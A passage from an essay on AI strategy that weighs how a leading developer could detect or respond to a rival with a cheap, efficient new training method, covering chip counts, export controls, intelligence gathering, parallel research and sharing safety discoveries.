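Inspectors can look for large computing projects by tracking chip sales, data centres and electricity use. This works well against a follower that needs as much computing as the leader, but badly against one that makes an efficiency breakthrough, because a count of chips measures physical computing, not effective compute.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, a small cluster by the leaders' standards. The brain-like system that Byrnes imagines would take about 165 times less computing to train than V3. If 64 chips ran as fast as those in DeepSeek's main training run, they could train it in under 11 days. An inspection system that could detect 64 chips would also pick up a huge number of universities and ordinary businesses.

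A count would still give some warning if the first version of a new method were inefficient, or if the challenger needed a much larger cluster to turn a promising experiment into a dangerous system. It can't do so if the experiment and the finished system both fit in one room. In Gan's results, too, monitoring that both countries would pay for fails when a follower can keep up without using the leader's ideas.

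Export controls have a similar weakness. In his November essay, Amodei argues for maintaining them while seeking coordination with China, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports three bills for this purpose. Limiting a rival's chips can protect a lead in current methods and so make a pause less risky, but it would do little to slow a challenger whose method needs few chips.

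### Intelligence on rivals

Information about people and ideas could reveal a project that uses too little computing to show up in a count. A company can follow what researchers publish, where they move and which laboratories suddenly raise money. Intelligence agencies can also look for secret programmes abroad. Both methods work best when someone already has a reason to watch a particular group.

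Finding a project is also easier than judging it. Japan's Fifth Generation project was not secret, yet American experts who visited it disagreed about whether it was a threat. An analyst who found an obscure team with an unusual learning algorithm would have to decide whether the algorithm was as important as the transformer or one of the many ideas that never work at scale. Having the leader's researchers test the idea could give a better answer than collecting more information about the team.

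Better security will make this kind of intelligence harder to gather. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving its most sensitive models to highly restricted computing clusters and plans to put more research in similar environments to protect its methods. This should protect its lead by keeping followers from borrowing its ideas. But if every laboratory does the same, each will know less about the others. As in the 1983 patent-race model, the longer a leader takes to learn of its rivals' progress, the larger the lead it needs before it can relax.

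### Research on several paradigms

A leader that is already working on a new method doesn't need to find out who else is working on it. Even if the leader hasn't had the crucial idea, having a small team with the right skills could shorten the time it needs to copy that idea. Cutting that time from a year to a few months could determine whether the leader recovers before the loss of its lead does lasting harm.

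Continuing small experiments during a pause, as Anthropic is doing, is the only one of these remedies that directly responds to a cheap new method instead of trying to detect it. But these experiments won't cover every possibility. The leader may have nobody working on the approach that succeeds, or the method may show its advantage only at large scale.

The research could also produce the dangerous breakthrough it was meant to guard against. A leader would then have to decide whether to use a method whose risks it didn't understand. Before using a significant algorithmic advance in training, Anthropic now assesses how safe it is and how easily people can monitor it. Such checks lengthen the copying time, so a leader that wants to copy safely should allow for them when deciding how long it can pause.

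### Sharing safety discoveries

Developers could agree to tell one another about serious accidents, warning signs and ways to make systems safer. Anthropic's policy already includes a modest promise of this kind. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it. Amodei also mentions that the United States and China have taken steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

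Such agreements wouldn't reveal a new method unless it had already caused an accident or its inventors chose to report it. They could make it less dangerous for a challenger to overtake the leader, because the challenger would have access to what others had learned about safety. How much that helped would depend on how the challenger's system worked. Advice about protecting a system from theft would probably still apply, but a technique for checking a language model's written reasoning would be useless for a system that didn't reason in words.

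Sharing the new method would remove the challenger's advantage, but it would also give every careless developer a cheaper way to build powerful AI. A safer agreement would have the challenger show the method to a few trusted evaluators, who could warn other developers of its dangers without explaining how to build it. A small challenger would need an incentive to agree, such as money, computing or help with safety testing. The leader would have to make the offer publicly, since it wouldn't know whom to approach.
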